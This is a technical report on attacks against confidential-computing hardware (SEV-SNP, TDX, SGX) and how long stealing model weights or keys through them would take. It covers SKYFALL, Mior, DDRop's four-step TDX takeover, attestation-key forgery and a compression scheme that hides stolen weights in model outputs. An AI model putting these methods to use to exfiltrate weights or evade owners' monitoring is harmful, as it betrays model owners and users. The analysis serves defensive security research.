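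The attack still had to get a virtual machine's secrets into the cache at a moment when the hypervisor could look for them. When a confidential virtual machine stops running, the processor saves the machine's registers to an encrypted area of memory that the hypervisor cannot read. When the hypervisor starts the machine again, the processor reloads them. The processor normally clears traces of the machine's data before the hypervisor regains control.

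The team found a gap in this routine. The hypervisor can instruct the processor to start the virtual machine under conditions that guarantee failure. Before the processor detects the problem, it brings part of the saved state, decrypted, into the first-level cache. It then abandons the start and returns to the hypervisor. The Hacker News reports that it skips the usual cleanup. The virtual machine has not executed any instructions, but some of its register values are now in the cache in plaintext, under a micro-tag that the hypervisor can match.

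The team used this method to recover saved register values and then a disk-encryption key. To get the key, they modified a test machine's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers. A real victim's kernel would not pause there, but the researchers say a hypervisor can use the single-stepping framework SEV-Step to advance the virtual machine until the key reaches the registers.

This claim is reasonable, because Wilke and colleagues had already used SEV-Step to follow a disk-encryption routine closely enough to recover its key by other means. Still, the demonstration left out the search for the right instruction among the millions that a running operating system executes, because the changed kernel made it unnecessary. That search is often the laborious part of an attack on a confidential virtual machine.

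A low leakage rate should matter less once the host has found the right instruction. A paused machine's registers do not change, so in principle the host can repeat the failed start until it has read each bit reliably. The host also has very little to read, because a core of this kind has only sixteen general-purpose registers of eight bytes each, and a 32-byte key would fill four of them. The summary of SKYFALL gives no leakage rate, but even an attack that took a second per bit would read the key in under five minutes.

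SKYFALL can read only a small, fixed selection of a virtual machine's ordinary memory, so it cannot read through that memory from start to finish, as Foreshadow could with an enclave. The most valuable part of the attack is its access to registers, which expose the data the virtual machine is computing on when the host stops it.

The team also used the same collisions to obtain decrypted microcode updates and the saved state of System Management Mode, both of which AMD protects from everyone who uses the processor. System Management Mode is reserved for the machine's firmware and runs out of sight of the operating system and the hypervisor. Neither kind of data belongs to a customer's virtual machine, but both show that the flaw extends to data the processor handles for its own operation, which a defence that guards programs' data misses.

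AMD gave the flaw an identifier, CVE-2026-40671, and prepared updates, even though side channels are officially outside what SEV-SNP promises to protect against. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the technology, lists them first among the attacks it excludes, on the ground that a virtual machine and its hypervisor share caches, branch predictors and other parts of the core. In practice, AMD has still treated leaks of actual contents as flaws to fix.

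### A faster way in

Mior, a second attack on SEV-SNP, became public in the same week as SKYFALL but does not use transient execution. Another team at ETH Zurich interfered with SEV-SNP's start-up, when a security processor on the chip fills in the table that records who owns each page of memory. The team diverted some of those entries to a graphics card it controlled. This left part of the real table blank, including the entry that protects the table, so the hypervisor could then rewrite the protections.

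Once the researchers controlled the table, they turned on debugging for a confidential virtual machine that was set to forbid it, and used the security processor's debugging commands to read and change the machine's memory. The Hacker News reports that this succeeded in all 1,000 attempts. The researchers could also make a malicious virtual machine produce the attestation report of a harmless one.

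Mior requires more access than SKYFALL. The attacker must control both the hypervisor and the BIOS, the firmware that starts the server, and must have a device such as a graphics card attached. The team tested it on a single Zen 5 processor. But an attacker who meets those conditions can read memory through a regular command, without having to repeat races or average out noise, so the low speeds of transient execution attacks don't limit such flaws.

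### Intel TDX

Published attacks on Intel's confidential virtual machines, known as TDX, have so far mainly used devices attached to the memory or side channels that reveal patterns of activity. None of those described here uses transient execution to read a TDX machine's memory directly.

Researchers have shown that a host can control the timing of a TDX machine, which is half of what an attack like SKYFALL needs. *Lost in the Pages* (2025), a study of recovering program code from SEV-SNP machines, credits this to TDXDown, which brought single-stepping to TDX. Intel had designed TDX with a countermeasure against single-stepping, which TDXDown bypassed.

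A host can also watch where a TDX machine reads and writes. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) built a framework that does this on realistic workloads, from medical analysis to AI inference. It locates each of the victim's accesses to within a 64-byte cache line, but does not reveal the data in that line.

AMD received *TDXRay* before publication in case the attack affected SEV-SNP. It replied in a notice that the techniques were already known, documented and outside its threat model. Together with AMD's response to SKYFALL, this shows that the company accepts a host seeing which addresses a confidential virtual machine uses, but not what those addresses contain.

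Attackers with physical access have gone further against TDX. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module and drops selected writes. The processor later reads back the old contents, which still decrypt correctly, and cannot tell that they are out of date. On TDX, the researchers used this to put a confidential virtual machine into debug mode and to forge attestation reports. The board runs at the memory's full speed, and someone with access to the server can install it in minutes.

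TDX therefore has a better record against transient execution than SGX or SEV-SNP, but that record is too short to rely on. AMD's processors also appeared free of data sampling for six years, until a systematic automated search found otherwise.

### What the published speeds measure

Most of the evidence on how fast these attacks leak data comes from outside TEEs, particularly from three recent Spectre-type attacks, none of which took anything from a TEE.

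Branch Privilege Injection, which a group at ETH Zurich published in May 2025, exploits a delay in how Intel's branch predictors track privilege. It let an ordinary program read the kernel's memory on an up-to-date Linux system at 5.6 KiB per second, with 99.8 percent accuracy.

VMScape, from September of that year, is much slower. It lets a tenant's virtual machine read the host's memory at 32 bytes per second on a Zen 4 processor, with nearly 100 percent reliability, according to the security company Kaspersky. At that rate, an attacker who knows where a 256-bit key is stored can read it in one second. All generations of AMD's Zen design up to the fifth were vulnerable, along with some older Intel chips. An attack on a confidential virtual machine has to work in the opposite direction, with the host reading the guest's memory.

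TONTOU, from August 2026, is slower again. Antipov (2026), in *18 минут и пароль root у хакеров*, puts it at 5.47 bytes per second and reports that it obtained a Linux administrator's password in 18 minutes. Linux stores a password as a scrambled string of around a hundred characters, which would take about 20 seconds to read at that rate, so nearly all of the 18 minutes must have been spent on something else. A leakage rate doesn't include the time an attacker spends preparing the attack and finding the secret, which can be most of the total time when the secret is small.

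The reported rates also measure different things. Meltdown and VMScape read addresses the attacker chooses, while ZombieLoad and Downfall sample whatever data happens to be moving through the processor. Downfall's three bytes per second is the rate at which it recovers finished keys. ZombieLoad's 40 kilobytes per second is a rate of raw samples, so comparing the two figures doesn't show that ZombieLoad steals keys thousands of times faster.

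Errors also matter more to an attacker with some secrets than with others. An error rate of one byte in 500 is barely a problem for a password, which the attacker can test, but a 32-byte key with one wrong bit won't decrypt the data.

Leakage rates also depend on the attacker's position. A program that attacks a kernel runs at full speed and can repeat its measurement thousands of times per second. A host that single-steps a confidential virtual machine works far more slowly, but it can choose when to measure more precisely than the program ever can, so a rate from one setting cannot be converted into a rate for the other. The processors tested also differ, and a manufacturer may since have fixed the flaw behind any given figure.

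Covert channels are a separate case because the program that holds the secret is written to send it. *SNPeek* (2025), a toolkit for analysing side channels on SEV-SNP, includes one that carried data out of a confidential virtual machine at 497 kilobits (about 62 kilobytes) per second, nearly 2,000 times as fast as VMScape. This is a realistic threat, but only if the owner runs someone else's untrusted code inside the virtual machine.

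The table below excludes covert channels. Only one of its speeds comes from an attack on a TEE. That attack, by Gast and colleagues, tracked the victim's activity with performance counters and did not use transient execution. Its speed is a minimum, calculated from the key length and the attack time. The table also omits the thefts from SGX and SKYFALL's theft from SEV-SNP, because the results described above for them are recovered secrets, not rates.

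| Attack | Was the victim in a TEE? | What the attack read | Speed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterSEVeillance (2025), not transient | Yes, SEV-SNP | A 4,096-bit RSA key | Under 8 minutes, so at least 1 byte per second | Full key |
| Meltdown, fast version | No | Kernel memory | 466 KiB per second | Almost 12% wrong |
| Meltdown, careful version | No | Kernel memory | 137 KiB per second | No errors |
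| ZombieLoad (2019) | No, in the speed tests | Values loaded by another program | About 5 to 40 KB per second, by variant | Almost no errors in the fastest variant |
| Downfall (2023) | No, in the key tests | AES keys of 16 and 32 bytes | About 10 seconds per attempt, so 2 to 3 bytes per second | 100% and 86% of keys at the first attempt |
| Branch Privilege Injection (2025) | No | Kernel memory | 5.6 KiB per second | 99.8% correct |
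| VMScape (2025) | No | Host memory, from a guest | 32 bytes per second | Nearly 100% |
| TONTOU (2026) | No | A Linux administrator's password | 5.47 bytes per second | Password recovered |

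## How long would it take to copy a whole model?

The time a theft takes depends on the size of the secret, the speed of the leak after allowing for errors, the share of the time the secret is within reach, and the number of leaks running at once. Stealing a key usually takes seconds or minutes. At published speeds, copying a model with a trillion parameters through a single leak would take from about three months to several thousand years. An attacker with many machines can shorten that considerably, and some attacks avoid the long wait altogether.

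### Allowing for errors

Suppose a leak delivers R bits per second and a fraction e of them arrive flipped, with a 0 in place of a 1 or the reverse. The attacker cannot tell which ones are wrong. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, worked out the highest rate at which reliable data can pass through a channel like this:

useful rate = R × (1 − H(e))

H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

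H is the binary entropy, which measures how much information the attacker lacks, per bit received, about where the errors are. With no errors, H is 0 and the useful rate equals R. If half the bits arrive flipped, H is 1 and the useful rate is zero, because the received bits are no better than random guesses. Even at an error rate of 5 percent, H is about 0.29, so the attacker loses about 29 percent of the raw rate.

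*Leaky Frontends* (2021), a study of leaks through the part of the processor that fetches and decodes instructions, reports speeds and error rates for several covert channels out of SGX enclaves. The fastest sent 35.2 kilobits per second with 0.68 percent errors, for a useful rate of 33.1 kilobits, or about 4.1 kilobytes, per second. Another sent 13.6 kilobits per second, but its 13 percent error rate cut the useful rate to 6 kilobits per second. *PAGE404* (2026), a study of Nvidia chips that closely couple a CPU and a GPU, describes a covert channel with a raw rate of 8,100 bits per second and 4 percent errors, for a useful rate of 767 bytes per second.

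Shannon's rate is achievable only if the sender adds redundancy to the message so that the receiver can find and correct errors. The sender in a covert channel can do this, but the victim of a side-channel attack does not, so the attacker usually has to read each bit repeatedly, which lowers the rate much more. At 5 percent errors per reading, an attacker who wants a 95 percent chance of getting all 256 bits of a key right needs about seven readings of each bit, and loses 86 percent of the raw rate instead of the 29 percent lost at Shannon's rate.

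The difference can change which attack is better. The fast version of Meltdown read 466 KiB per second with almost 12 percent errors, and the slower version read 137 KiB per second with none. If the errors are flipped bits, the formula gives the fast version a useful rate of about 219 KiB per second. But an attacker who reads everything three times to remove errors gets only 155 KiB per second, with about 4 percent still wrong, and would probably prefer the slower version. For a side channel, the formula therefore gives an upper limit, and the times below are closer to the shortest possible than to what an attacker should expect.

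### From a rate to a time

The rest of the calculation is a division:

time = secret size ÷ (useful rate × fraction of time exposed × number of independent channels)

The secret is exposed whenever a part that the attacker has not yet read is in plaintext where the attack can reach it. Channels are independent if each delivers data that the others do not. Two programs that sample the same buffer and get the same values count as one channel.

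The following table is an illustration that assumes a single channel, a round figure of 1,000 useful bytes per second, and a secret that is always exposed.

| Secret | Size | Time at 1,000 useful bytes per second |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 32 bytes | 0.03 seconds |
| 8,192 intermediate values of two bytes each | 16 KB | 16 seconds |
| 8 billion parameters of two bytes each | 16 GB | 185 days |
| 1 trillion parameters of one byte each | 1 TB | About 32 years |

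The 8,192 intermediate values are roughly what one layer of a fairly large model produces for one token. Leaking the trillion parameters takes about 30 billion times as long as leaking the key, at any leakage rate. Developers tend to replace their leading models within a year or so, so a model that took 32 years to steal would be long obsolete.

Published rates run from far below 1,000 bytes per second to far above it. The next table applies some of them to the same secrets, still assuming full exposure and one channel. It corrects for errors where the error rate is known and otherwise assumes there are none. The slowest rate is the 5.47 bytes per second that Antipov gives for TONTOU.

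| Source of the rate | Useful bytes per second | 32-byte key | 8 billion two-byte parameters | 1 trillion one-byte parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TONTOU | 5.47 | 6 seconds | 93 years | 5,800 years |
| VMScape | 32 | 1 second | 16 years | 990 years |
| *PAGE404*, covert channel between GPU users | 767 | Under 0.1 seconds | 241 days | 41 years |
| *Leaky Frontends*, covert channel out of SGX | 4,100 | Under 0.1 seconds | 45 days | 7.7 years |
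| Branch Privilege Injection | 5,600 | Under 0.1 seconds | 33 days | 5.6 years |
| Covert channel out of SEV-SNP | 62,000 | Under 0.1 seconds | 3 days | 186 days |
| Meltdown, careful version | 140,000 | Under 0.1 seconds | 32 hours | 83 days |

None of these rates comes from an attack that took parameters out of a TEE, and the rates from ordinary programs probably overstate how fast an attacker could extract data from one. In the *Leaky Frontends* tests, one group of covert channels was 25 to 30 times slower when the sender was inside an enclave than when it was outside.

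Even so, the table shows that size protects some models far better than others. An attacker who could read a TEE at the speed of Branch Privilege Injection would have an 8-billion-parameter model in about a month, and a determined attacker could wait that long. The argument from size is much stronger for the largest models. RAND (2024) relies on it in a study of how to secure model weights. The study assumes that frontier models take up terabytes and will keep growing, which would make theft easier to monitor or prevent.

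The division also works only if the attack can reach every part of the secret. *SKYFALL* cannot scan a virtual machine's memory, so an attacker using it to copy parameters would have to stop the machine repeatedly as different parameters passed through the registers.

Data-sampling attacks also make it hard for the attacker to recognise the captured data. An attacker looking for a key can test each candidate on some ciphertext, but parameters look like noise, and no such test exists for a single parameter. *CacheOut* (2020) partly solved this problem on Intel processors. Its attacker runs on the same core as an SGX enclave and chooses which of the enclave's addresses will leak, so it does not need to recognise the data by their content. *CacheOut* could therefore recover large secrets with no particular structure, such as images, which earlier sampling attacks could not do. It worked on a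 machine with Intel's then-latest microcode and full protection against the earlier attacks. A thief of parameters would want this kind of control, but a one-megabyte image is only a millionth the size of a one-terabyte model.

### Many leaks at once

A popular model runs on many servers, and a thief could attack them all. If 1,000 machines each leaked 1,000 useful bytes per second, and each attack read a different part of the model, copying a trillion one-byte parameters would take 12 days, compared with 32 years with one machine.

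The twelve-day estimate depends on dividing the model among the attacks without overlap. Attacks that can choose an address, as CacheOut's could, can each take a different thousandth of the model. If they instead receive whatever data happens to be passing, they will collect many duplicates. Suppose the model fills about 16 billion cache lines and each sample is a random one of them. The attacker then needs about 24 times as many samples as there are lines to be reasonably sure of having them all, because late in the process nearly every sample is a repeat. Copying the model would take about nine months instead of twelve days. Collecting 95 percent of the lines would take only about five weeks, but the attacker would still have to work out where in the model each line belonged.

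Each core can leak separately, so a single server can also contain many channels. If the TEE spread its work over the 256 cores of a large Diamond Rapids processor and every core leaked at the illustrative rate, one server could leak the trillion parameters in 45 days, and 1,000 such servers together could leak them in just over an hour.

That calculation ignores practical problems. The attacker's code would have to share every core with the TEE, which would slow the model noticeably, and so many simultaneous measurements would disturb the caches that the cores share. Still, the calculation shows that the 32-year figure depends heavily on the assumption of one channel. An intruder on one server can't easily add more channels, but a dishonest cloud provider controls every machine that runs the model and can schedule the attack on all of them. For such a provider, the time depends mostly on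 how fast each core leaks and how often the parameters pass through it.

### Why a thief cannot compress the model first

Someone who already has a model's parameters can shrink them before moving them. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, studied how much this would help an attacker who has broken into an inference server and can read the parameters in plaintext. The owner inspects everything that leaves the server, so the attacker hides the stolen data in the model's ordinary answers to fake user accounts. Brown and colleagues calculate the number of days as:

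T = (M × c) ÷ (E × N × s)

M is the size of the model in bits, and c is the fraction of that size left after compression. E is the amount of data each account receives per day, N is the number of accounts, and s is the share of the output in which the attacker can hide data. This formula has the same structure as the one for side channels, with accounts in place of machines.

The example model has 1.8 trillion two-byte parameters. The attacker has 200,000 accounts, each of which receives ten pages of text a day, and can use a tenth of the output. At that rate, the theft takes 6,000 days, or about 16 years. Compressing the model 32-fold cuts this to 188 days. If each account also receives one image a day, the theft takes 118 days without compression and less than four with it.

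Engineers already compress models, typically by a factor of two to four, to make them cheaper to run. They can't go much further because the compressed model has to stay fast and accurate. An attacker can compress the model further because the stolen copy can need a lot of repair before it works well. Brown and colleagues divide each layer's parameters into small groups and replace each group with the nearest entry in a short codebook. They then do the same with the remaining errors, up to four times. After the theft, the attacker rebuilds approximate parameters from the codebooks and trains the model briefly to recover its performance.

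This worked well on a small model, Qwen2-1.5B. At 1.15 bits per parameter, its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 56.5 to 54.9. Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, but going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. The repair used a billion tokens of training data, about 0.01 percent of what the developers used to train the model. A model with random parameters scored no better than guessing after the same training, so the knowledge must have come from the stolen parameters.

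The results for larger models are less conclusive. Qwen2-7B fell from 70.5 to 48.5 on the same test at about 1.5 bits per parameter, and still lost five points at 3 bits. Brown and colleagues gave that model only 50 million tokens of repair training, a twentieth as much, which may explain some of the loss. Bigger models may well be easier to compress, as they argue, but their suggestion that Llama-3-70B might still perform well after 160-fold compression is a conjecture. They base it on how closely the compressed parameters match the originals, and they did not run the compressed model on any test.

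None of this helps a side-channel attacker, because a program has to process the plaintext parameters to build a codebook, and the attacker has them only after they have leaked. In Brown and colleagues' formula, c therefore stays at 1 during the leak. The attacker can compress the parameters to move them somewhere else, but only after the 32 years it takes to leak them.

The owner may have done some of the compression already. A trillion parameters stored at four bits each take up 500 gigabytes, which would leak in 16 years instead of 32 at 1,000 bytes per second. Compression can go further if the attacker gets its own program into the TEE, because that program can read the plaintext, compress it and send it out through a covert channel. At 1.15 bits per parameter, the 497-kilobit-per-second channel out of SEV-SNP could carry a trillion parameters in 27 days. An attacker in that position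 would normally use the network, but might need the covert channel if the owner were watching the network closely.

Brown and colleagues also estimate the chance of copying the model without being noticed. They assume that the owner has a 0.1 percent chance of noticing the attack on any given day, so the chance of success is 0.999 to the power of the number of days the attack takes. In their text-only example, that chance is about 0.25 percent without compression and 83 percent with it.

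If the owner has a 0.1 percent chance of noticing the attack each day, a single leak that runs for 32 years has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of escaping notice. Spreading the leak over 1,000 machines for 12 days raises that chance to nearly 99 percent, provided the 0.1 percent covers all the machines together. But if each machine has its own 0.1 percent daily chance of revealing the attack, the parallel leak is no safer than the slow one, because the number of machine-days under attack is the same. Brown and colleagues concede that a fixed daily probability is a simplification, since a busier attacker is easier to spot. And a provider that attacks its own customer has little to fear from its own monitoring.

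### When the parameters sit in a GPU

The large models that would take longest to copy usually run on GPUs. For an attack on the CPU, the exposed fraction is then zero if only the GPU holds the key, and small if the CPU's TEE decrypts the parameters during loading.

Suppose a server loads its model once a week and this takes ten minutes. The parameters are then exposed for about a thousandth of the time, so copying the model takes 32,000 years instead of 32. At 1,000 bytes per second, each load leaks 600 kilobytes, so a one-terabyte model would take about 1.7 million loads. A hostile host can force more loads by restarting the TEE, but the owner may notice the key requests. The host can also pause the TEE halfway through a load to keep the parameters exposed while it reads them. The load would then last as long as the theft, which is 32 years at this rate, and the owner is bound to notice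 the delay.

Nvidia's confidential GPUs still need a TEE on the host CPU, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), a comparison of the cost of running language models in CPU and GPU TEEs. All data between the two chips passes through a buffer in encrypted form. The H100 does not encrypt its own memory or its direct links to other H100s, so H100s have to go through the host to communicate securely with each other. The next generation, the B100, encrypts both, but in 2025 no cloud provider yet offered it in confidential mode.

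A lack of memory encryption mainly helps an attacker who can physically tap the memory. It doesn't by itself let software on the host read the parameters. It is harder to say whether transient execution or a similar flaw could do that on a GPU, because the published GPU attacks have mostly recovered information other than parameters.

*PAGE404* is a recent example. On Nvidia's GH200, the hardware automatically moves pages of memory between the CPU and the GPU, and one user can detect the delays that another user's pages cause, even when Nvidia's partitioning feature is supposed to isolate them from each other. The researchers could tell workloads apart with around 90 percent accuracy or better, and estimate how many tokens a language model had processed to within about five on average. They could also learn something about the CPU workloads of a user who was not using the GPU.

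*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of side channels in AI chips, describes an older attack called Leaky DNN. When a GPU switches between users, the delays reveal the types of layers in the victim's model and their order. RAND considers a model's architecture harder to protect than its parameters because it is much less information, which an engineer could even memorize. A leak of a few bytes per second is fast enough to steal it.

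The two attacks show that users who share a GPU can learn about each other's activity, but neither attack read any parameters or targeted a GPU TEE. The rate at which a GPU TEE might leak parameters remains unknown, and it would be unwise to assume it is zero.

Some designs for cheaper hardware deliberately give up the protection that a model's size provides. Most consumer GPUs have no TEE, and running a whole model inside a CPU's TEE can make it up to 50 times slower. Researchers have therefore proposed keeping only the sensitive part of a model in the TEE and running the rest on an unprotected GPU. *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested five such approaches against an attacker who also had access to public models. The attacker's copies of these partly protected models were about four times as accurate as copies of a model entirely inside a TEE, and in the worst case almost as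 accurate as copies of a model with no protection.

Li and colleagues blame the order of work in the older designs, where the owner trains the model first and divides it only after private information has spread through all the parameters. They instead start with a public model, which can stay outside the TEE, and train small private "slices" to go inside the TEE. For language models they use LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. In their tests, this protected the model as effectively as putting all of it in the TEE, with about a tenth of the computation.

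They leave side channels out of their threat model, which matters because a slice is much smaller than a whole model. A LoRA slice with 20 million two-byte parameters, a plausible size, takes up 40 megabytes. It would leak in 11 hours at 1,000 useful bytes per second, and in about two weeks at VMScape's 32 bytes per second. An attacker who combined the slice with the public model would have the complete private model.

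### Attacks that read memory directly

Mior and DDRop are not limited by the leakage rate, because they turn on a confidential virtual machine's debugging interface and use it to copy the machine's memory. Copying a terabyte from a single machine would take 12 days at one megabyte per second, which is slow for copying memory, and 17 minutes at one gigabyte per second.

Mior uses the graphics card to divert SEV-SNP's start-up. The ETH Zurich team believes that AMD's security processor checks the entries it has written by reading them back, and the card can return the expected values. The Hacker News reports that start-up then finished without errors. The attack also worked with ciphertext hiding turned on, an optional feature that stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted form of a protected machine's memory. The team had to modify the server's BIOS to leave the chip's memory-routing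 settings unlocked, which they regard as fair because AMD's threat model treats the BIOS as untrusted. XCA's *Mior* (2026), the team's summary of the work, classes it as a software-only attack, so a remote intruder with enough control of the server could in principle carry it out.

The parts for one of DDRop's circuit boards cost $159, not counting assembly and development. After one brief visit to install the board, the attacker works entirely in software. De Meulemeester and colleagues describe how dropped writes open up a TDX machine:

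1. The host asks Intel's TDX module to set up a new page table for a virtual machine that the attacker controls. The module writes empty entries, and the board drops those writes, so the table keeps entries that the attacker prepared earlier.
2. With these entries, the attacker's virtual machine can map its own memory onto any physical address in the server, including the records that control other virtual machines.
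3. The attacker overwrites the part of the victim's record that contains its debug setting. The record is encrypted under a different key, so the new contents decrypt to random noise, and each attempt has a 50 percent chance of turning debugging on.
4. The host copies the victim's memory in plaintext through the debugging interface, then puts the original record back. The victim keeps running, and its attestation reports look normal.

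The model in the earlier GPU example needed at least 25 H100s, so four servers with eight GPUs each would hold it. One board for each server would cost $636 in parts. That is far less than the model is worth, so the practical obstacle is getting into the data centre, which a technician, a supplier or a government with a legal order could do.

According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the researchers showed the theft of memory only in TDX's default mode, which Intel calls logical integrity. In the optional cryptographic integrity mode, an attacker can no longer tamper with a victim's record, but can still forge the attestation of its own virtual machine.

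XCA's *Staleus* (2026) describes an attack on AMD processors that is comparable to Mior. The attack makes the security processor's view of memory differ from that of the ordinary cores. A malicious hypervisor can use this difference to forge the records that govern a confidential virtual machine, and can then read and write anywhere in that machine, even though the machine has passed attestation.

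An ordinary software fault can leak memory far faster than a transient execution attack. The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) reports that in November 2026, researchers used a flaw in KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, to read 127 gigabytes of a host's memory from a rented virtual machine at the cloud company DigitalOcean. At the 32 bytes per second Kaspersky gives, VMScape would need about 126 years to read as much. The host was not using a TEE. Memory encryption is a good defence against a fault like this, because the researchers would have read a confidential virtual machine's memory only as ciphertext.

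Mior, Staleus and DDRop defeat that defence, but all three read the CPU's memory, so an attacker who wants parameters stored in a GPU has to copy them as they pass through the CPU's TEE. This is easy at these speeds because the host can pause the load and copy everything. If only the GPU has the key, even a complete copy of the CPU's memory contains the parameters only as ciphertext, and the attacker would have to obtain the key instead.

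## What can a stolen key unlock?

The estimates of 32 years and more apply only if the parameters themselves have to pass through the leak. Usually they don't, because the host already stores the encrypted model or can copy it from cloud storage, and lacks only the key. The ciphertext can travel over an ordinary network, where a terabyte takes under 15 minutes at ten gigabits per second.

The main objection to relying on a low leakage rate is that even a slow leak can expose a key quickly. For the theft of a 32-byte key to take a year, a defender would have to limit the leak to about one useful bit every 34 hours. TONTOU, the slowest of the published leaks compared earlier, is more than five million times faster than that. But a TEE that serves a model handles several kinds of key, and a thief can do much more with some than with others.

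### Storage and sealing keys

The key that encrypts the stored model is the most direct target, because a thief can use it on their own computer without further access to the TEE.

The owner can encrypt the model again under a new key after the old one is stolen, but the old key still decrypts any copy of the old ciphertext. Changing the key helps only if the thief has not yet copied that ciphertext, or if the owner later releases a better model.

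A confidential virtual machine also has a disk encryption key, the kind of key that *SKYFALL* recovered. The All Systems Go! conference talk *Disk encryption using attestation for Confidential VMs* (2026) proposes keeping this key with a key broker, which releases it only after verifying the virtual machine. The machine encrypts its disk with a random key when it first starts, and fetches the same key at every later start. This keeps the key out of the host's storage, but each restart brings the same key back into the TEE, so a host that can restart the machine gets repeated chances to read it.

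As van Schaik, Kwong and colleagues explain in *SGAxe* (2020), the processor derives an enclave's sealing key from its built-in secret, its security version, and either a hash of the enclave's code or the identity of the developer who signed it. If the developer chooses the hash, each version of the enclave has its own key. Choosing the signing identity lets all of that developer's enclaves on the processor derive the same key, so one leak exposes everything they have sealed with it. Someone who steals the key can also alter the data and reseal it, and the enclave will accept the result.

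A sealing key works on only one processor. An update that raises the processor's security version produces a new key, but the old one still opens data that the enclave sealed before the update.

The SGAxe attack used *CacheOut* to take a sealing key from the quoting enclave, the Intel enclave that signs attestation reports. Intel had responded to the 2019 data-sampling attacks by overwriting the core's buffers whenever the processor switches between programs. CacheOut gets around this by pushing data out of the first-level cache after the overwriting, which sends the data through a buffer again. The host gets the right data into the cache by swapping enclave pages in and out of protected memory, as in Foreshadow.

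The test machine was a Core i9 with every update then available. Intel's software erases the sealing key immediately after use, so the researchers used page faults to stop the enclave after it loaded the key but before it erased it, and never let it run again. The host could then read the idle enclave's memory, and no precaution in the enclave's own code could prevent this.

AES, the cipher involved, expands its 16-byte key into 176 bytes of "round keys". Over five runs, the attack read about 84 percent of those bytes correctly, and the researchers could not tell which ones were wrong. But each byte can be calculated from two others, so an ordinary laptop found the correct sealing key within seconds by checking the bytes against each other.

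### Attestation keys

The operating system on the test machine stored an encrypted copy of the attestation key on disk. The attacker only had to leak the 16-byte sealing key to decrypt it. A model owner has to worry about the same kind of theft on a larger scale.

A stolen attestation key lets a thief pose as a TEE so that other parties hand over their secrets, but it doesn't decrypt any data itself. The thief puts their own public key in a forged report, and the key broker then encrypts the model's key for the thief instead of a real TEE. The thief also needs the model's ciphertext and a way to reach the broker, perhaps with a customer's credentials. A hostile host is likely to have both.

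The broker's other checks don't help much. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, a template for setting up confidential AI systems, includes tests in which the system has to refuse if someone modifies the virtual machine's software, turns off the GPU's confidential mode or lets the supporting certificates expire. These tests assume that the signed evidence is accurate. A thief with the attestation key can write in the software hash and firmware version the broker expects, neither of which is secret.

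To test their stolen key, van Schaik and colleagues forged a report for an enclave that didn't exist. They put the sentence "This enclave should not be trusted" where the hash of the enclave's code should have been. Intel's attestation server replied that the report was OK and signed its reply. A newer version of the server's interface would have added a warning that the enclave might need protection against Load Value Injection, but it gave that warning for nearly every Intel machine then available.

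Unless the broker accepts only particular processors, a thief can forge an attestation report with a key from any processor of an accepted type. The thief can therefore buy one and attack it in private for months, instead of attacking the machine that runs the model. The leakage rate hardly matters in that case, and the model's owner sees no sign of the attack until the forged report arrives.

Intel can revoke a stolen attestation key so that its server rejects reports signed with it, but Intel first has to learn of the theft. SGX's original attestation scheme also had an anonymous mode, which Intel did not recommend as the default. In that mode, a signature shows only that the signer belongs to a large group of processors, so an attacker with one stolen key could impersonate any of millions of machines.

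Revocation also fails if a service keeps accepting machines it should reject. *How Stuff Gets eXposed* gives the example of PowerDVD, which relies on SGX to protect the keys for Ultra HD Blu-ray discs. Its maker could not realistically make every customer install a firmware update, so PowerDVD still plays these discs on outdated machines. The researchers ran it on an outdated machine and extracted that machine's attestation keys.

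AMD limits the damage by changing the key whenever the firmware's security version changes. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) explains that each chip has a 32-byte root seed, which the processor hashes repeatedly to produce the signing key, with fewer repetitions for newer firmware. A hash is practically impossible to reverse, so a key stolen from old firmware doesn't reveal the key for newer firmware and is useless if the owner insists on the latest version.

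This protection fails if someone gets the root seed, and Shen and Qin did so on Milan, the first generation of EPYC processors with SEV-SNP. They ran their own code on the chip's security processor and exploited a missing write protection. The attack uses only software but does not involve transient execution. One of their two methods reveals a single bit of the seed each time the server restarts. If a restart takes five minutes, reading the whole seed takes about 21 hours, whereas reading two terabytes of parameters at the same rate would take around 150 million years. An attacker who has the seed can forge reports for any firmware version. The seed is part of the chip and an update cannot replace it, so an owner who knows that a chip's seed has leaked has to stop trusting that chip.

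### Forged attestation on current hardware

The TEE.fail attack, published in October 2025, shows what an attacker can do with stolen attestation keys on newer servers. The attack is physical, but a forged report works the same way however the attacker got the key. Chuang, Seto and colleagues built their equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, using tweezers and a soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000.

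On Intel servers, SGX and TDX both depend on one Intel enclave, which holds a key that certifies the attestation keys. The researchers extracted this certification key from a machine that Intel's attestation rated as fully up to date. They could then certify their own attestation keys and sign any SGX or TDX report on any computer.

The attack got past Nvidia's GPU attestation without breaking the GPU. It targeted applications built with dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running software in TDX machines. With control of the CPU's attestation, the attackers could present a genuine GPU report from a different computer as their own. One of the applications, a front end for a language model, passed Nvidia's attestation while running without any TEE protection, so its users would have had no sign that the operator could read their prompts.

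The result on AMD was narrower. The researchers extracted signing keys from the OpenSSL encryption library inside a confidential virtual machine on a Zen 5 processor, even with AMD's ciphertext hiding on, but did not report taking AMD's own attestation key. A thief can use a stolen signing key to impersonate the program that owns it, but not to forge a report from AMD's hardware. XCA's Mior attack can forge those reports without stealing a key.

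Intel says that physical attacks like TEE.fail are outside the scope of its protections. AMD says the same in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and adds that it plans no mitigation. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption on current processors.

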